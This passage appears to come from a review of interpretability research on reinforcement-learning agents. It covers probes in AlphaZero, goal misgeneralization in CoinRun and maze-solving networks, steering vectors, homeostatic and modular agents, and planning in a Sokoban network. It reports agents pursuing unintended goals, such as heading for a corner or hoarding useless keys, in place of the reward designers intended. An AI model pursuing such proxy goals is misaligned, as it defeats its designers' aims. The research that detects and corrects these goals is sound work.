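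Probe accuracy also varied between blocks. Information about checks and possible captures built up over the early blocks, as expected in a convolutional network, which needs several layers to follow a bishop's long diagonal. Accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. Later experiments on Leela tested look-ahead by intervention. Accuracy for threats and material peaked early and then fell. Later blocks may have used and discarded this information, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

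The probe's errors also revealed a consistent difference between Stockfish's overall score and AlphaZero's own assessment, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. Among the positions with the largest errors, there were 12 in which the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a pending capture because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently took the capture into account.

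To test how the concepts relate to the network's output, researchers predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts alone. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Before seeing any of these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. His agreement with the measurements makes it more likely that the concepts matter to AlphaZero's play, though all of the evidence is correlational.

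In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline across layers in a different type of network, a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". McGrath and colleagues' more cautious interpretation also applies here, since a concept that becomes hard to read may only have changed form.

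### Concepts that people did not have

Probes cannot find a concept that nobody has defined, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for useful concepts that chess players lacked. They described the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published it in 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

One of their methods compares the continuation AlphaZero chose with a weaker one it rejected. It searches for a direction v in the activations along which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high as the rejected one, favoring a direction that involves few activations. This is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

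Most of these directions may not mean anything, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrate it and checked whether the network's moves in other positions became more like AlphaZero's. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games could.

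Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. This is a demanding test of whether a direction is meaningful, because the players had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen. But four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and a grandmaster may find AlphaZero's move for a very different reason.

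### From "decodable" to "used"

A successful probe has at least three possible explanations: the network computes the concept, the concept was easy to read from the input anyway, or the probe learned to compute it. Researchers use control tasks to detect the third. In the grid, they could assign each of the 25 squares a random colour and train a probe to report the colour of the coin's square. The colours play no part in the network's task, so the probe would have to learn them itself, for example by memorising a colour for each position. If it scored 95% on "is the coin to the left?" and 90% on the colours, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) would be only 5 points, too little to support a claim about the network.

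McGrath and colleagues used a related control, training probes to predict a random number for each chess position. They also trained probes directly on the input. Those probes could recover simple piece counts, so finding the counts in a hidden layer reveals little about training. A layer can make information about the board easier to extract, but it cannot add any that the input lacks.

An untrained network is a useful baseline for the same reason. Its random weights still combine the input into thousands of new quantities, and a probe may find a suitable mixture among them. Only the improvement over this baseline is due to training. In AlphaZero, for example, probe accuracy for Stockfish's overall score was low early in training and later reached 0.75, which is evidence that training produced the improvement.

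Even a probe that passes all these checks may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Changing the input to separate the two is difficult in chess. If a queen is pinned against its king, a researcher cannot move the queen out of danger without exposing the king to check. Changing the activations tests more directly whether the network uses the information, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Research on the Sokoban agent combines probes with changes to the activations.

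Drives are even harder to find by reading activations alone. The coin's position may be decodable from a grid agent that heads only for the corner, so decoding it does not show that the agent is seeking the coin. People also cannot label examples of a drive they have not thought of. Factorization, sparse autoencoders and searches for new concepts do not need labels in advance, but a person must still recognise what these methods find. If the diversity hypothesis is right, recognising it will be hardest after narrow training, which is also when the intended goal and an accidental one are most likely to coincide.

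## Two goals in one maze-solving network

An unintended goal is easier to look for inside a network once the agent's behaviour has revealed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained several agents that pursue the wrong goal, and other researchers later examined the internals of one of these networks.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

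One of the agents played CoinRun, the platform game from the previous section. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent could still dodge the obstacles and run to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin it was meant to collect.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so a coin count is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the gap may exist only because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

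To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device", a fixed rule d that links situations to actions without any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agent is still higher than p_device on average. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting square changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the definition is mostly useful conceptually.

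Another of their agents received reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, although during training they were only a means to the reward.

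The CoinRun agent also had a mismatch between its policy and its value function. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases. Its policy had learned to move right, while its value function had learned to predict reward at the wall. The value function does not affect the agent's actions after training, so this is not quite a submodule conflict. But it does guide the policy during training, so the mismatch shows that a policy can acquire a different goal from the one its training signal favours.

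### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training for network n, the cheese lay on a random free square among the top-right n × n squares. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, examines the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a small image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese could be several squares from the top-right corner, so the network had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner to earn the full reward. In new mazes, it sometimes led the mouse to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally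 to neither.

The researchers wanted to know whether the choice was predictable. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, and that had the cheese outside the training region. Always guessing "cheese" was right in 71.4% of these mazes. A logistic regression on three distances was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not seen. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater:

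- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The last of these is surprising because the mouse cannot walk through walls. If the agent were only minimizing the time to its reward, the distance that mattered would be the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

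However, the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the decision square lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, whereas leaving out the distance from cheese to corner lowered it to 75.9%. The researchers also ran the regression on 13 networks with different training regions, including this one. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the decision square was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in another, while the other two coefficients kept their signs in all 13.

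### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change the network's choice of action only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. At the decision squares of 200 mazes, the most probable action changed 40% of the time when the cheese positions differed and 11% of the time when they matched.

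The 40% could not realistically have been 100%, because two cheese positions often call for the same move and the mouse may be heading for the corner anyway. But the 11% should have been close to zero if the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's position, so they must also affect it in some other way. A control experiment supports this conclusion. The table shows the average change in action probabilities across all free squares of 30 mazes.

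| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, but most of the effect of those channels remained when the cheese stayed in place. Mini and colleagues found these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implied. They suggest that the way they chose channels may have favoured those with large effects of any kind, and that averaging over all squares can hide large changes at a few decisive squares.

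### Moving the target by hand

If the channels pass the cheese's position to the rest of the network, a researcher should be able to insert a false one. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the single corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It sometimes ignored the false position too, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

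To measure the effect, they took the shortest path from the start to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable, but P is not a success rate. If a mouse takes each of ten correct steps with probability 0.9, P is 0.9, but the mouse completes the path without a wrong move only 35% of the time.

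In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, raised it to 0.695. The size of both edits was tuned for the strongest effect. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, but the edits still raised P for them.

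These experiments reach the second rung of the ladder, because the edits often sent the mouse where the researchers intended. It is less clear that the edits changed a goal. Painting a piece of cheese onto the input picture would also redirect the mouse, without changing its goals. Channel 55 may only represent where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there.

### The cheese vector and where it failed

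Mini and colleagues also tried steering the network. They recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, removed the cheese, recorded them again and took the difference. They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to move towards the cheese at the decision square.

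Adding the vector had no effect, though it should have made moves towards the cheese more likely if the vector represented the strength of a drive towards cheese. Subtracting it also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. Both failures make sense if subtracting the vector mainly stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. Adding it would then only duplicate information the network already had. With the vector subtracted, the mouse behaved in many mazes just as it would have with no cheese present, but in a few it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

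To make a corner vector, the researchers altered a maze so that its path reached higher into the top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

### Several goals or visual shortcuts?

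Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, much as shard theory would predict. Their strongest evidence is that they could influence cheese-seeking and corner-seeking separately and combine the two interventions. But the network might have one general tendency to move up and right, plus a visual shortcut that draws the mouse to cheese when it looks close. This simpler account fits two other findings. Straight-line distance may affect whether the mouse goes to the cheese, and the cheese vector seems to affect detection of the cheese rather than motivation to reach it.

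The mouse follows corridors, so it can't be using the crudest version of the shortcut, simply moving towards nearby cheese, which would keep running it into dead ends. In one pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, it was also far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up by another researcher, looks for where in the network the two tendencies meet. It compares mazes that differ in a single wall, which changes the way to the cheese from up to right. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was much more active when the way was up. When this channel was highly active and the cheese was in its training region, the cheese almost always lay upward, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time that the channel was highly active, but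 this usually didn't take it towards the cheese. Channel 73 behaved similarly for "right". When it was highly active and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but towards the cheese in only about a third of cases.

These late channels seem to represent the next move, whichever destination it serves. If the cheese and the corner require different moves, the network must choose between them, at least partly, before or within these channels. The researcher also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward. But it is weak evidence about goals, because the mouse starts in the bottom left and seldom needs to go up in these mazes, so weakening an "up" signal would probably help any agent reach the cheese.

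Two experiments could help decide between the accounts. Researchers could look for activations that, when changed, alter how often the mouse chooses the cheese, while a probe on later layers can still decode the cheese's true position. If the network has a separate goal of reaching cheese, such activations should exist, and changing them should be able to make the mouse choose the cheese either more or less often. Researchers could also use the ablation test for submodule conflicts from the first section. If a single computation produces both tendencies, ablating it should weaken them together.

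### Goals in other agents

Later work suggests that other agents store their targets differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller convolutional network trained on Heist. In this maze game, the agent needs a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The network had no separate channel for each object. When the researcher swapped the object at the end of a corridor, the same channels were active but at a different level.

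The researcher then added the same constant to every activation in a layer and ran the agent in a maze without locks. Without an offset, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. With an offset of +4.8, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze with these offsets.

The thesis traces this to strongly negative activations in regions the agent still has to visit. These activations return towards zero once the agent collects the object there, so an upward shift resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. Setting activations to zero over chosen regions made the agent avoid those regions every time, whichever object was there. Sparse autoencoders found no separate features for the different objects. Most of these results come from one checkpoint of one small network,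 and the offsets may act through a mechanism that the network does not normally use to choose its target. Still, a search for a channel specific to red keys would have failed here, although the agent clearly pursues them.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a less successful search. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a game of survival, combat and toolmaking. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes trained directly on the observations did just as well, because the situation often makes the best next action obvious. Steering with the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued.

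The researcher had more success changing weights, by training copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanting the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy. The researcher takes this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no general mechanism that could accept a new one. But the transplanted weights come from further training, so they show how small a change can produce a new goal and may not show where the original agent stored its old ones.

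Decision transformers take the total reward they should obtain as an input, so researchers can vary part of the target without editing activations. Bloom and Colognese studied one in 2023, and Mini and colleagues cite their study among the few interpretability studies of agents trained to act. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes.

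### Predicting the wrong goal from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict an agent's goals from its training history instead of its internals. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, with 100 episodes per pair.

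To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1, and the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way.

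After the second stage of training, the agents often still pursued goals from the first, even features that no longer brought reward. If both stages shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new. Shape influenced their choices more than colour did. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The proxy an agent learns therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the objects.

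Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's goals by a few variables. It simulates training by adjusting them to increase

J = P(goal) + τ h(P(goal))

where P(goal) is the simulated chance of reaching the training goal, h measures the randomness of the outcome, and τ controls how imperfectly the simulated agent pursues the goal. The final variables give a prediction for each pair of objects. The predictions were accurate, even for kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit the method. This is evidence on the fourth rung of the ladder without the mechanism on the third. The variables belong to the simulation, and the networks may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

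### Training against the wrong goal

More varied training can prevent some of these errors. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. In both cases, the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

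Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a method that does not need this knowledge. Regret in a level θ is the reward that a policy π loses compared with the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may well leave this habit in place. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the mazes where the current policy has the most regret. For this mouse, it would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

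They prove that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal whenever the share of such revealing levels is no larger than the training error. By contrast, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε on average under any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can generate the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find minimax policies, and some agents trained with these methods still pursued the wrong goal.

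## Agents with several bodily needs

Researchers who studied the maze network had to infer its goals from behaviour before they could look for them in the activations. Agents with simulated bodily needs are easier to check, because their designers write the needs into the reward. Researchers therefore know what some of the trained network's drives should be before they examine it, and can investigate where any other tendencies came from.

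### Reward for reducing a need

The usual framework is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed as a theory of how animals learn to keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Each internal variable hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level. The drive D is the distance of the whole internal state from its set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which D falls:

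D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)  and  r = D before − D after

The exponents n and m determine how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one. "Drive" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the literature on agents. It refers to D, a number that changes from moment to moment, rather than to the agent's lasting tendency to lower D.

Suppose an agent has set points of 5 for food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. Its food level is 2 and its water level is 3, so the shortfalls are 3 and 2. A meal adds 2 to food, and a drink adds 2 to water.

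| Situation | Shortfalls (food, water) | D | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3, 2 | 9.85 | 5.73 | 0.85 |
| After one meal | 1, 2 | 4.12 | 0 | 3.12 |

The agent should eat first. A second meal would take its food level as far above the set point as it was below, which gives no reward, so drinking becomes the best action. The drink reduces thirst by the same amount in both rows, but its reward is almost four times as large once the agent is less hungry. Keramati and Gutkin show that exponents with n > m > 1 produce this effect, along with the more familiar effect that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A unit in the network that tracks the expected reward from water would therefore also respond to hunger, and a researcher could easily mislabel it.

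A fixed reward per meal would not depend on the agent's needs in this way. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that later rewards count for less. In discrete steps, the total discounted reward is

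r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase the total only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the first drive minus the last. An agent that almost starved along the way would then score as well as one that stayed comfortable throughout.

A drive can produce behaviour that seems to contradict it. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the cooling when the cue appeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a drive towards normal temperature learned the same response. Someone who saw only the ninth day might wrongly conclude that the agent's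 drive was towards a higher temperature.

### One network or four modules

An agent with several needs has only one body, so it must have a way to prioritize them. The homeostatic formula sets the priorities in the reward, before the agent has learned anything. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with one that sets them later, when the agent chooses an action.

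The environment is a small grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. The agent starts in the middle and observes the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and the levels of its four needs. Each level starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. While the agent stays at one resource, the other three levels keep falling, so conflict between its needs is unavoidable.

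Both agents learned Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in the current situation. One was a single network trained on the combined reward, with the exponents from the example above. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, each trained only on the reward for one need. The two agents had the same total number of weights, about 1.09 million. Every module received the full input, including the levels of the other needs.

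To choose an action, the modular agent added up the modules' Q-values and usually took the action with the highest sum. An invented case with two needs shows what this rule can do:

| | Left (food) | Right (water) | Up (some of both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Water module | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The agent goes up, although that action doesn't have the highest value in either module. If the food module's values were three times as large, the sums would be 18, 8 and 16, and the agent would go left. A module's influence therefore depends on the size of its values.

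The modular agent and the single network differed most clearly in exploration. Reinforcement learners usually take random actions early in training so that they do not settle on the first passable strategy. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from one step to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with all of them and, with only one step, matched or beat the best single networks. They suggest that when one module determines the action, the agent reaches situations that the other modules would not have chosen, and those modules learn from them.

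Halfway through the 30,000 training steps, they fixed one need at 20, a level the agents had never experienced. The modular agent kept the other three needs stable, while the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover. The team's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same robustness in changing environments and found that modular agents also coped better with a growing number of needs.

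However, the 2022 comparison changed the reward as well as the structure of the network. With n = 4 and m = 2, a module's own drive is the square of its shortfall, so relieving thirst from 2 to 0 always gives the water module a reward of 4. In the single network, a need fixed at 20 is 15 away from its set point and dominates the combined formula, so relieving the same thirst gives a reward of only about 0.04. The single network may have neglected its other needs partly because meeting them brought almost no reward. A fairer test would train a single network on the sum of the modules' separate rewards.

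*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* provides some support for modularity that doesn't depend on this formula. Its agents' modules divide the work by type of computation instead of by need. Agents without this division generalized worse even after ten times as much training.

### A forager among predators

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues study a single recurrent network in a much larger world, ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares of which the agent sees only 9 × 11 at a time. Cows provide food but become scarce where the agent has eaten, so it has to move on and come back later. Lakes provide water and never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent can recover from fatigue only by sleeping, and it cannot move while asleep. Each episode uses a new arena.

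The reward at each step is

R = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy))

where s is +1 if the variable is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. The agent earns 0.5 when all four are above half. The paper describes the reward as positive only in that case, but the formula still gives 0.3 with one variable below half and 0.1 with two. Nothing in it rewards exploring, remembering places or avoiding predators, except through their effect on these four variables.

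The researchers first analysed behaviour with methods from research on foraging animals. They divided each long path into segments and found that agents began an episode by looping out from the starting point and back. Each loop went in a new direction, and the loops gradually widened until the agents had covered much of the arena. Ants and bees make similar loops in unfamiliar surroundings. The agents then mostly travelled directly between food patches they already knew. A clustering algorithm given only turning angles and step sizes separated three kinds of movement. The shortest-range kind occurred mainly near food, and the middle-range kind often occurred near predators.

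The researchers fitted a regression to 7,978 choices by five agents to find out how they chose between known patches. The best predictors were a recent visit to the patch and the number of cows seen there. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators and slightly preferred those where their estimate of their own position had been poor. But the regression explained only a small part of the variation (pseudo-R² of 0.12). It also left out distance. A patch the agent has just visited is usually close by, so the preference for recent patches may be partly a preference for near ones.

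Agents without a recurrent network, and so without memory, got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. To see what the memory contained, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes on its 512 activations, using the first three-quarters of each episode, and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They take this as evidence of implicit planning, since the agent has no planner or explicit world model.

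The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the probes did better than chance only when the designers gave the agents an extra training objective, which was to report their own position relative to the start. Second, a future position can be predictable without a plan. If an agent far from its starting point usually turns back, its current position is already a good predictor of where it will be 50 steps later. The researchers did not change the activations to see whether the agent then took a different route, so the evidence is only correlational.

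### Drives that nobody wrote in

Every drive in the homeostatic theory and in the modular agents was designed. The modular agents explored as a side effect of conflicts among their four drives, although they had no instruction to explore and no module had a tendency to do so.

The foraging study comes closer to showing a drive that emerged in training. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they did not expect its agents' exploratory loops, because the objective contained no incentive to explore beyond what survival required. The role of the extra objective is less certain. The 2026 article credits it with inducing complex, animal-like behaviour, but the 2025 paper reports that removing it barely changed how agents moved, though they performed worse in large arenas. If the 2025 paper is right, the loops came from the survival reward.

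Even so, the loops may be only a means of finding food. The power-seeking theorems give reason to expect such behaviour, since knowing more food patches is useful for almost any need. To count as a drive in its own right, exploration would have to continue when it no longer helped, just as the key-collecting agent kept gathering useless keys. Researchers could test this by putting a trained forager next to unlimited food and water, with no predators, and seeing whether it still made its loops. The preference for patches with poor position estimates is a weaker candidate for a drive. According to the 2026 article, it appeared only in some runs, and such patches may differ in other ways, such as their distance from the starting point.

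### Where the conflict goes

The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Dulberg and colleagues' modules as competing when the agent selects an action, which makes their conflicts easy to record. In the invented example above, researchers can log both modules' Q-values and see that the food module favours left and the water module favours right. The forager's network outputs only one set of action probabilities, so researchers would need ablations to tell a conflict between hunger and thirst from a near tie.

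But each module is labeled by its reward, which may not match what it learned. The water module's resource was always concentrated around the same point, so the module, like the grid agent, could have learned to head for that place rather than for water. The log would still record this as a vote for water. Separate modules make it easier to see conflicts between the needs the designers named, but an unintended goal inside a module is as hard to find as in any other network.

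The modules' votes can also mislead because each module is likely to overestimate future reward. A standard Q-network estimates future reward as if it will choose every later action, but in the modular agent the other modules will often outvote it. Dulberg and colleagues discounted the future steeply (γ = 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one), which limits the error. The error could be much larger in an agent that has to look further ahead.

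When each need has its own module, the combining rule thus resolves conflicts between them. This helps researchers as long as the rule is simple. If it is a sum, anyone can check it and calculate how much a module's values would have to grow before the agent took the action that module values most. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a more complex arbitrator might perform better, such as another reinforcement learner that continually adjusts the weight of each need. Researchers would then have to interpret the arbitrator too, because it could learn priorities that nobody gave it.

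## How a Sokoban agent forms and revises plans

The evidence that the forager makes plans is only correlational. For an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have also edited the plans and traced them to particular channels and weights.

### Extra time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

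Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. The DRC is a convolutional network with a memory and no built-in world model or planner. Its three layers each have 32 channels laid out like the board, and it keeps their contents from one move to the next. Before every move, the network makes three passes through all three layers, each starting from what the previous one left in memory. A small network at the end turns the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

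The layers are convolutional, so information about a box or wall spreads mainly one square at a time, although a shortcut also sends board-wide averages and maximums to every square.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

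To test whether extra time helps the DRC, researchers held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though the board did not change and so gave it no new information. A simpler network with memory but no grid layout did not improve. The gain is expected if the DRC was working out a plan, but extra steps might also help a network that only needed time to spread information across the board.

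In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC to find out what the extra time does. Six steps of waiting raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. In levels it solved only with this wait, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a level that the agent makes unsolvable unless it has time to think first.

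The agent also got more time by sometimes walking in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues, who call this pacing, recorded 13,702 loops, most of which started in the first five steps. Making the agent wait for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced this penalty, the agent replaced more of its pacing with waiting, but the combined number of pacing and waiting steps hardly changed.

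Most of the pacing is therefore unlikely to be a flaw. Nobody rewarded it directly and the step penalty discouraged it, but training produced it because it helped the agent solve levels. Pacing seems to be a means to that end rather than a goal in itself, since most of it stops once the agent has had enough time.

### Decoding a plan from each square

People usually associate planning with programs such as MuZero, which search through an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning inside a DRC, using a definition that doesn't require such a model. It defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By this definition, an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it chooses actions.

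They expected the network to store its plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so researchers can label a square only after the episode ends.

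Their simplest probes received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which weights the five answers equally. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board. Including the surrounding squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

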